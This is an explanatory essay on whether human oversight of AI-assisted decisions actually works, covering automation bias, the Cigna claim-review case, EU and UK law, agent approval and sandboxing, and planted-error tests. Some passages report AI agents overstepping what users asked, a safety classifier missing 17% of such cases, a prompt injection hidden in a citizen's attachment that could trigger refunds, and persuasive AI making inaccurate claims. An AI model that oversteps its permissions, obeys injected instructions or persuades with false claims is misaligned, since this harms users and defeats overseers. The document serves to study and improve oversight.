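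People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered a changed step accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but the experiment doesn't show that any of the exercises worked better than no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no prompt.

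Participants rated the exercise about a changed step as more helpful, although it had the worst results. An organisation that chooses a design by asking its staff which they prefer could easily choose the wrong one.

### Uncertainty, and evidence on both sides

A display of uncertainty is meant to show people when to check the AI's advice. Ms Hale's 71% chance of leaving already expresses some uncertainty, because she might stay, but it doesn't show how much evidence the figure is based on. If 10 of 14 similar customers left, the true rate for customers like her could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. If 3,550 of 5,000 left, it is probably between 70% and 72%. A manager who saw these ranges would know to give much less weight to the score based on 14 customers.

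The display helps only if the stated uncertainty is accurate and people use it properly. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did worse with the AI's probabilities than without them when the AI was uncertain. The phone company should also specify what is uncertain. It could be very confident that Ms Hale will leave but have almost no idea whether a discount would stop her.

*Evaluative AI* leaves out the recommendation altogether. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as presenting competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". For Ms Hale, one hypothesis might be that she is comparing prices. The screen might show her falling usage as evidence for it and her two complaints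 as evidence against it, since both were about signal and neither mentioned her bill.

Advice that presents evidence for several explanations gives the manager a reason to consider more than one, and no single answer to defer to. It also takes longer to read, and a novice may struggle to weigh the evidence. Yin and colleagues want to build such systems on computational argumentation, which represents claims and the relations between them in a form that a computer can evaluate. Several models could then produce competing arguments about the same case. Their position paper sets out a research programme and gives no evidence that people decide better this way.

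*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared forms of support directly. It randomly assigned 290 people to one of five conditions, which ranged from no AI, through a plain recommendation and a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues, to evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. In each trial, people judged whether a theme was present. The study measured how well they could tell the difference and also how inclined they were to answer yes, using the *decision criterion*:

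c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of cases with the theme in which the person correctly says it is present. F is the share of cases without the theme in which the person wrongly says it is present. Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A negative c means the person leans towards saying the theme is present.

As the title suggests, equal performance can conceal a difference in bias. Suppose two managers read complaints to find customers with poor signal, and half of the customers have it. The first manager finds 80% of them and wrongly includes 20% of the others. The second finds 90% and wrongly includes 30%. Both are right 80% of the time, but the bias measure c is 0 for the first manager and −0.38 for the second. If missing a customer is worse than making an unnecessary call, the company should prefer the second manager, but it could not tell this from accuracy alone.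 Changing the form of advice could similarly shift a manager's bias without changing their accuracy.

### Advice that argues its case

Language models can now write a persuasive case for almost any recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive language models are in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had prepared in advance.

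The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers at raising real money. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

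The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

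People were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

These numbers may not apply directly to the retention manager, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, the topics were political or charitable, and the conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. The manager has a customer's file to check and much less time for each case. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading would help little at work, because the manager may approve the offer as soon as they have read the argument for it.

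Instructing a system to "explain why this is the right offer" is quite close to asking it to persuade. The manager may find ten reasons for a discount more convincing than three, even if the extra seven are weak or false. If the acceptance rate then rises because the writing has become more persuasive, the company could mistake the increase for a sign of better advice.

Arguments can also be useful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that supplies a lot of information could leave people better informed, as long as it is accurate and they can absorb it. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. The phone company could keep much of this benefit by limiting the system to a few claims and showing the record behind each one. For example, the claim "she complained about price" should appear next to the complaint itself,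 so that the manager can see if it was actually about signal.

Arguing both sides is only a partial solution, because the side with the longer list has an advantage if people are influenced by the number of claims. The company could require three points for and three against every offer, but this would make a bad offer look debatable when the evidence is one-sided. It would be better to let the lists differ in length and say how strong each piece of evidence is, so that a randomised test of 5,000 customers counts for more than three anecdotes.

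### Which form the manager needs

The phone company can use different forms of advice for different customers. The following combination is a reasonable place to start, although nobody has tested it on retention managers and much of the evidence comes from games and general-knowledge questions.

In a routine case, such as a customer who has complained only about price, a single recommendation is probably best. To remain actionable, it should include its cost and the tested results of the main alternatives, but it doesn't need a persuasive paragraph. Making the manager decide before seeing the recommendation would take hours across hundreds of similar cases and might achieve little. If the manager has no time to read even the short version, the company should let the system send offers in these cases, and the company should check the results.

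An *urgent* case might be a customer who phones to cancel and is waiting for an answer. The employee who takes the call also needs a single recommendation. The recommended action should be within the employee's authority, already tested by the company, and easy to complete without more help. A plain discount may be better than a new contract with six conditions, even if the company's best negotiator would get a better result with the contract. The employee can't be expected to catch errors during the call, so someone should review a sample of these calls later.

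Ms Hale's case is unusual. An experienced manager should first get an alert, with her usage and both complaints on the same screen, and write down what they would do. The system can then show the options it considered, including no contact, with the evidence for and against each. The manager can still add the call about the mast if it isn't among them. A new manager would probably benefit from seeing the options sooner, because alerts helped novices less in the chess experiment. If 30 customers a month need this and each takes ten minutes, it will take five hours of the manager's time a month.

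The company will need a rule based on complaints as well as scores to pick out these cases. Otherwise, the manager will never get an alert about Mr Pryce.

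## What a person needs in order to be in charge

The phone company's rules allow the retention manager to reject any offer on the list. This is *formal authority*, and it doesn't show whether the manager could have stopped Ms Hale's discount in practice. A person has *effective control* of a decision if, in their ordinary work, they could notice that a recommendation is wrong and change it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, makes a similar distinction between nominal approval and effective control. For Hill, a signature authorises an action only if the person signing knows about the relevant uncertainty and has a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action.

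### What effective control requires

Effective control requires the power to refuse, relevant information, competence, time, and freedom from penalty for disagreeing. A manager who lacks only time still has little control, because the other four are of little use without it.

A person with the power to refuse also needs the power to change what happens next. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

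Relevant information can get lost before it reaches the person who approves a decision. In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a certain supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summarising, the executive reads that "analysis identifies Option A as optimal". Nobody has lied, and each summary may have been reasonable. Hill calls this loss *qualification attrition* and suggests that AI can make it worse by producing more summaries that look complete, and producing them faster. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens.

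Competence means knowing the work well enough to recognise a bad recommendation, and knowing where the system tends to fail. Courts and police in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

Time is the easiest condition to check, because it only takes arithmetic. At five minutes a file, the manager needs 83 hours a month to get through the list, and the company can compare that with the hours it provides.

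Whether people can override a system without being penalised is harder to see from outside. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisors had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Heavy workloads and poor guidance also made it difficult for advisors to intervene.

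Someone can meet all five conditions and still not want to intervene. The EDPS therefore includes "fitting intentions" in its own list of conditions, taken from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients debt notices when the income they had reported didn't match tax records. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many staff passed them on without a proper check. The phone company would create the same problem if it paid the manager a bonus for every offer sent.

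### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, rejected claims for tests and treatments that patients had already received. Cigna had a list, PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), of the procedures it accepts for each diagnosis. A computer flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

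PxDx seems to be a matching rule rather than machine learning, and Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that it is an "algorithm", but the doctor who signs faces the same problem either way.

According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica also reported that one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Over 40 eight-hour days with no other work, that doctor would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. So even if the true average was several times higher than 1.2 seconds, this doctor had no time to read patients' files. This estimate assumes that the 121,000 figure, which comes from a spreadsheet, counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna didn't respond to detailed questions about the figures.

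Cigna gives its fullest reply in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side sets out its case. The company describes PxDx as a way to speed up the approval of covered services and to direct the remaining claims to doctors for "review and sign-off". The two accounts differ on most of the conditions:

| Condition | ProPublica's account | Cigna's account |
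|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Doctors signed denials in batches | Doctors could approve a denial if they agreed with it |
| Relevant information | Doctors did not open the patient's file | Doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information |
| Competence | The reviewers were doctors but did not use their medical judgement | Doctors could rely on policies based on medical evidence |
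| Time | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | The figure is inaccurate (Cigna gives no other) |
| Freedom from penalty | Doctors got monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared cases | Not addressed |

The scorecards show that Cigna measured speed, but ProPublica does not report that it punished anyone for being slow.

Cigna's best argument is that a doctor doesn't always need the patient's file. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists none of them, a brief look may be enough to apply the policy. But the policy can be wrong for a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test.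 Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

One case can't show how often the denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal few of the errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Figures from Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans don't give an error rate for PxDx either, because they cover requests for approval before treatment, under a different kind of plan. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals, and about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned, according to figures cited by a congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents and also reported by ProPublica.

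The most important decisions came before any doctor saw a claim. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying for every such test without review. Cigna estimated that listing the test would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, less than the few hundred dollars that former executives told ProPublica a conventional denial could cost to process. Whoever added the test to the list had far more control over those claims than the doctors who later signed the denials.

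### What the courts have decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The main ruling so far, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), rejected that argument. It found that the plain language of such a plan doesn't allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

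California law also requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to make such denials. The judge wrote that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

This is a significant ruling on formal authority, but the court did not find that Cigna did what the patients allege. At this stage of a case, a US court generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and asks whether they would break the law. The court also dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits and found that three of the six had not had a PxDx review. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter and that there were no such letters for these three, and the patients offered no contrary evidence.

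Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients ask on 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a wider class. The California court still has to decide whether the reviews were lawful, and had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

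### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, cover human oversight of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The phone company's retention model is probably not high-risk, but a model the company used to choose between job applicants probably would be.

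As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The two articles cover the power to refuse, information and competence fairly directly. They cover time and freedom from penalty only implicitly, through general terms such as "support" and "authority". Neither article sets a minimum time, though a deployer would struggle to call oversight effective if its well-trained staff had only a second per case.

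Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it requires awareness of the bias but leaves unclear what anyone has to do to prevent it. A provider could simply display a warning, which would not reduce the workload of a manager with a thousand names to get through.

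The duty may also fall on the wrong party. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but workload, training and working conditions also contribute to automation bias, and deployers control those. A software vendor can't, for example, hire a second retention manager. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think courts should read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty. They also argue that Article 14 should require measures that actually reduce the bias, because it requires oversight to be effective. Both are interpretations rather than settled law.

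Enforcement will be difficult too. Awareness is a state of mind, and as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, a single bad approval rarely proves bias. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as decision time stamps. People will also often disagree about what the right decision was. In one of their examples, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the system provider's own 80% standard. But interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably consider the result fair. If the recruiter approves the list, it is hard to tell whether this was automation bias or judgement.

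The Act could also lead people to rely on AI too little. Because it mentions only over-reliance, a provider might protect itself by urging people to doubt the system, and bad overrides can be expensive, as Zalando and the car-parts retailer found. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human error to keep humans in charge of decisions. They propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people use AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

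### Automated decisions under the GDPR and UK law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Refusing someone a loan would be significant enough to count, but a discount on a phone contract probably would not.

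An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision. A 2023 judgment on credit scores made this harder. SCHUFA, a credit bureau, argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had decided to refuse the loan. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They read the Court as looking at the whole process of granting a loan, not only at the formal powers of the person at the end of it. So a loan officer with full training and authority might not change the legal position if the score determines the outcome in nearly every case.

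The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes this test explicit. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. But the Act permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. In most cases, the British test therefore determines whether a person is entitled to safeguards, such as an explanation and the chance to contest the decision, rather than whether the organisation may automate it.

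### What an organisation can do

The EDPS guidance of September 2025 is more practical than the legislation. But it is not a legal interpretation, and some of its recommendations are better supported by evidence than others.

The EDPS's organisational measures start with working conditions and time. How much time staff get should depend on the judgement they have to make, because deciding whether a driver in a photograph is breaking the law takes longer than confirming that the photograph shows someone driving. Training should cover how the system works, when and how to override it, and examples of its past failures. The EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. In the greenhouse gas experiment, early errors made no difference, but workers saw them during the task rather than in training. Staff must also be able to override the system without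 fearing consequences, whether explicit or implied.

This last measure may not be enough to protect the people affected by decisions, because staff often share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer that wants its overseers to catch unfair decisions has to make fairness one of its goals.

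Among technical measures, the EDPS recommends models simple enough for people to follow, clear screens that don't overload the user, and controls that leave enough time to react. It also recommends explanations, but warns that they can increase over-reliance.

For important decisions, the EDPS suggests a second reviewer. The two reviewers can work one after the other, or without seeing each other's answers so that the first opinion doesn't influence the second. The AI Act will require a version of this for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At the phone company, a second review of all thousand customers would be a waste, but reviewing just the 30 unusual cases a month a second time would take only five more hours.

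Perhaps the EDPS's most useful advice is that an organisation should treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The phone company would then have to ask whether it would be willing to send these offers without a manager. If it wouldn't, the company needs either a better model or a real review of the offers.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

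In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. People are often unable to do what the rules expect. The rules also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. The agency then has less reason to fix the algorithm or to ask whether it should use one at all.

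The EDPS makes a similar point about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. According to the EDPS, the system's providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations.

One reply to Green is that oversight rules give people something to enforce. Cigna's patients have a case largely because their plans and California law required a doctor to make the decision. Without that requirement, a fully automatic denial might have been much harder to challenge. Green could answer that this protection came late. The patients sued more than a year after Cigna had denied 300,000 claims in two months, and they have no judgment yet.

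A better reply is to change what the rules demand, as Green proposes. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review and reject the plan. This would answer much of the objection, because an agency could no longer cite the presence of a human as proof of safety, but it would be slow and expensive. A company choosing between £5 phone calls doesn't need a public hearing, but it could reasonably demand evidence that the review works before paying a manager to do it.

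### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the system and the organisation behind it.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, had been watching a television show on a phone. US investigators found that the driver's distraction had prevented a timely response, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

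The case also illustrates the objection that Elish's idea could excuse people who really were careless. Watching television while supervising a car is a choice. If overseers never faced blame, some would take less care, and the people they are supposed to protect would suffer.

The five conditions help separate the two situations. If the retention manager had ten minutes for Ms Hale's file, saw both complaints and approved the discount without thinking, the manager should answer for it. If the manager had one second and the complaints were in another system, whoever designed the job should answer for it. In many cases both share the responsibility, which seems right for Uber and its driver. Hill likewise argues that people should be answerable in proportion to their influence and control, and that different people may be responsible for commissioning a system, approving its use and acting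 on its output.

This means an investigation starts with the design of the job. The EDPS recommends that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators ask why the system allowed so many alerts to build up, instead of why the controller didn't stop the failure.

### Approving every step an agent takes

An organisation's decision rights, or rules on who decides what, become harder to write when an AI agent does the work. To deal with one customer, the phone company's agent might read her bills, search her complaints, check the network department's schedule, compare offers, write a message, send it, record the result and book a follow-up call. If each customer takes twelve steps on average and the manager has to approve every step, a thousand customers a month will produce 12,000 requests. Approving them at ten seconds each would take 33 hours, and ten seconds is not long enough to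 understand most of them.

The steps can also be harmless individually but harmful together. An agent that exports a list of customers and then emails a supplier has taken two ordinary steps, but may have leaked personal data. Someone who approves the two steps an hour apart could easily miss the connection.

Software developers have the most experience with this, because coding agents ask for permission before they edit files or run commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests. An acceptance rate doesn't show whether people were checking, but Anthropic was worried about "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

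Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show whether this catches more mistakes, and people who keep using an agent may differ from those who give up.

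### Setting limits and reserving decisions

The alternative is to decide beforehand what the agent may do. Hill argues that authority over automated decisions may have been exercised earlier, when an executive approved the objectives, thresholds and permissions. Effective control can then come from governing that policy and its exceptions, without a person inspecting every output. For the phone company, the decision rights might look like this:

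| Action | Who decides | Limit or check |
|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's bills, usage and complaints | Agent | Only for customers on this month's list |
| Arrange a £5 call | Agent | One contact per customer a month |
| Give a £50 discount | Agent | 50 a day at most, and the manager can stop them all |
| Give a £200 handset or change a contract | Manager | Approves each case |
| Respond to a customer who has recently complained | Manager | Approves each case |
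| Spend more than £200 on one customer | Sales director | Approves each case |
| Change the budget, the limits or the agent's permissions | Sales director | Agent cannot access these settings |

With limits, the company can calculate the most it could lose before anyone notices a problem:

maximum loss = cost of one action × actions allowed per day × days between checks

For the discounts, this is £50 × 50 = £2,500 if the manager checks every day, and £17,500 if they check once a week. These figures don't include the loss from customers who leave because an unwanted call annoyed them, so the company needs a limit on contacts as well as on money.

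The limits have to be part of the software. Hill warns that a policy that can't interrupt a workflow provides little control, and that permission for a narrow use can silently become permission for a broader one. Telling the agent not to give away handsets is a weaker limit than giving it an account that can't order them. Coding agents can work in *sandboxes*, which similarly restrict the files and websites they can reach. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer needed to ask about actions inside the sandbox.

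Limits don't prevent mistakes that stay within them. The Indian grievance office had capped refunds at 5,000 rupees, but its agents could still have paid a refund within that cap because of an instruction hidden in a citizen's attachment. Having an official approve each step might not have helped either, since the official would have seen a small refund and a tidy summary. The office needs a different kind of rule, such as requiring an official to read the original complaint before the agents pay any refund requested in a document.

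A second AI can check actions when there are too many for people to review. Claude Code's auto mode does this, using a model to block actions that look risky or go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The sample is small, and a tired person clicking "approve" might miss more, but 17% still seems too high for actions that nobody can undo.

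The phone company should therefore reserve decisions for the manager if they are expensive or hard to reverse, or if the manager is likely to have information that the agent lacks. Ms Hale's case qualifies because of her complaints. The company also has to keep the number of reserved decisions small enough for the manager to meet the five conditions in each. With 30 a month, the manager can read the files and phone a customer if something looks odd, but with 3,000 the manager will go back to just clicking "approve".

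## How to test whether human oversight works

The phone company has limited what its agent may do and reserved the difficult cases for the retention manager. To find out whether the manager's review catches mistakes, the company would probably start with what its software already records, which is how many recommendations the manager accepts, how long the manager takes to review each one, which ones the manager overrides, and which customers leave.

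None of these figures alone shows whether oversight works. A 95% acceptance rate can come from careful review or from approving nearly everything unread, as with the two managers who both accepted 92% of the advice. Approval after one second rules out a proper review, but a file may stay open for five minutes without the manager reading it. The number of overrides shows how often the manager disagreed with the advice, but not whether the overrides helped. If fewer customers leave this month, it may be because a competitor raised its prices.

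An average can also hide the difference between careful and cursory reviews. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. Both are recorded as human decisions.

Liu and colleagues argue that organisations should evaluate the whole decision process, not just the model's accuracy. A tool that perfectly predicts how each person would respond to help achieves nothing if staff ignore it, while a weak one could improve outcomes by making staff more consistent. They therefore ask separately whether the prediction changes the decision and whether the decision changes the outcome. If the AI's advice doesn't change what the phone company's manager does, a more accurate model won't help. If it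 changes the manager's decisions but just as many customers leave, the company needs better offers. The company should compare the results with those it would get without the AI, perhaps by using a simple rule such as "phone everyone who has complained".

### Planting known errors

The company can put recommendations that it knows to be wrong among the ordinary ones and count how many the manager catches. Medical laboratories do something similar. They have to test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI's scientific judgement, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and then introducing one known change. For the phone company, the steps might be:

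1. Choose a kind of error that matters, such as a discount for a customer whose only complaints are about signal.
2. Have two experienced colleagues work out the right offer for some real customers, without seeing the system's advice.
3. Change the recommendation for some of these customers to the wrong offer, and leave it correct for the others.
4. Mix all of them into the monthly list, and set the software to stop any planted offer from reaching a customer.
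5. Count the planted errors that the manager rejects, and the correct recommendations that the manager rejects by mistake.

The company needs enough planted errors for a usable estimate. If the manager catches a share p of n planted errors, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The table uses a slightly more accurate version of this formula, and assumes that the manager catches 70% each time:

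| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

With 20 planted errors, the company can't tell a manager who misses half of them from one who misses one in seven. A hundred is enough for most purposes, and the company could reach that in five months by planting 20 a month among a thousand names. Testing how well the manager reviews the 30 unusual cases they read closely each month is much harder, because at three planted errors a month, reaching a hundred would take almost three years. The company would have to run a separate exercise, which the manager would know was a test.

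The correct cases matter because a manager who rejects everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells good cases from bad:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

H is the share of errors the person catches, and F is the share of correct cases they wrongly reject. Z is the same conversion to the normal curve as in the measure of bias, c. A manager who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct offers has a d′ of 2.17. One who catches 90% but wrongly rejects 30% has a lower d′, 1.81. With 100 errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example, so a test of that size couldn't reliably distinguish these two managers. Using 400 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16.

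A planted-error test measures only whether the manager catches the kinds of error the company thought to plant. A manager may be good at spotting discounts wrongly offered to people with poor signal, yet never notice that the model underrates customers who write letters. To test for omissions, the company would have to remove customers who clearly belong on the list, see whether the manager notices they are missing, and then put them back. Planting too many errors also changes how the manager reviews the list, because a manager who keeps finding mistakes will start to distrust the system.

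People did poorly in a similar test of overseeing an AI agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised agents whose work contained silent defects, which produce no error message. They resolved 27.8% of these in the first round and 51.4% in the second. One defect was in the refund code, and testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have come to zero. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the fault. An organisation therefore can't replace the test by asking staff how confident they are.

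AI companies have begun to plant failures in agents' work to see which ones their automated monitors miss, but they have done less to test the people who review what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and reports that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

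### Auditing accepted and overridden cases

The company can also look for the system's real mistakes by reviewing a random sample of past decisions. The auditor should see each file as it was when the manager decided, but not the recommendation or the manager's choice, and write down which offer they would have made. An auditor who sees the recommendation first may defer to it, as the manager may have done.

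Accepted and overridden cases need separate samples. If the manager accepted 950 recommendations and overrode 50, a random 150 of the thousand would include only seven or eight overrides. Suppose the company instead audits all 50 overrides and 100 of the accepted recommendations. The auditor agrees with 30 of the overrides, and finds that 8 of the 100 accepted recommendations were wrong. The company can then estimate how many errors got through:

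| | Number audited | System was wrong | Estimate for the whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 50 | 30 | 30 errors caught |
| Accepted | 100 | 8 | 76 errors missed |

The manager caught about 30 of 106 errors, or 28%. Someone who looked only at the overrides would have seen that 60% were right and might have been satisfied. The 28% is a rough estimate, because 8 errors in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 4% to 15%, which puts the catch rate between about 17% and 43%.

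Auditors have to judge a decision on what the manager could have known at the time. Liu and colleagues warn that counting "incorrect" switches by their results can mislead, because a sensible choice sometimes turns out badly. If the manager phones Ms Hale about the mast and she leaves anyway, the call may still have been the best option. The file may also leave out what the manager learned in a conversation, so a good override can look like a mistake. A one-line reason, written when the manager overrides the advice, would help.

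Auditors can't find people like Mr Pryce by checking the list, and sampling the other 99,000 customers at random would be inefficient. If 200 of them had given a clear warning that the system missed, a random sample of 300 would include fewer than one of them on average. The company would do better to sample customers who complained recently or who left.

### Randomising who sees the advice

To find out what the manager would have decided without the system, the company has to show the advice in some cases and withhold it in others, chosen at random. An audit doesn't provide this information.

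A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial like this between 2017 and 2019. A judge deciding on release before trial saw a risk score for defendants with even case numbers but not for those with odd ones. According to Liu and colleagues, showing the score made a negligible difference to the judge's decisions overall, though it seemed to make decisions about women more lenient.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the design of such a trial can itself change how people respond to advice. A county that adopts a risk score will normally show it to judges in every case. A judge who sees the score in only half of the cases may ignore it to treat all defendants consistently. The trial would then underestimate the score's effect in ordinary use.

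In one of their models, the chance that a person follows advice they disagree with rises with the share of past cases in which they saw advice:

J = b + a × (share of cases with advice)

Suppose that two managers at the phone company have b = 0.2 and a = 0.6. In 40 of every 100 cases, the system recommends an offer that the manager wouldn't otherwise make, and in the rest they agree. The company could randomise in two ways:

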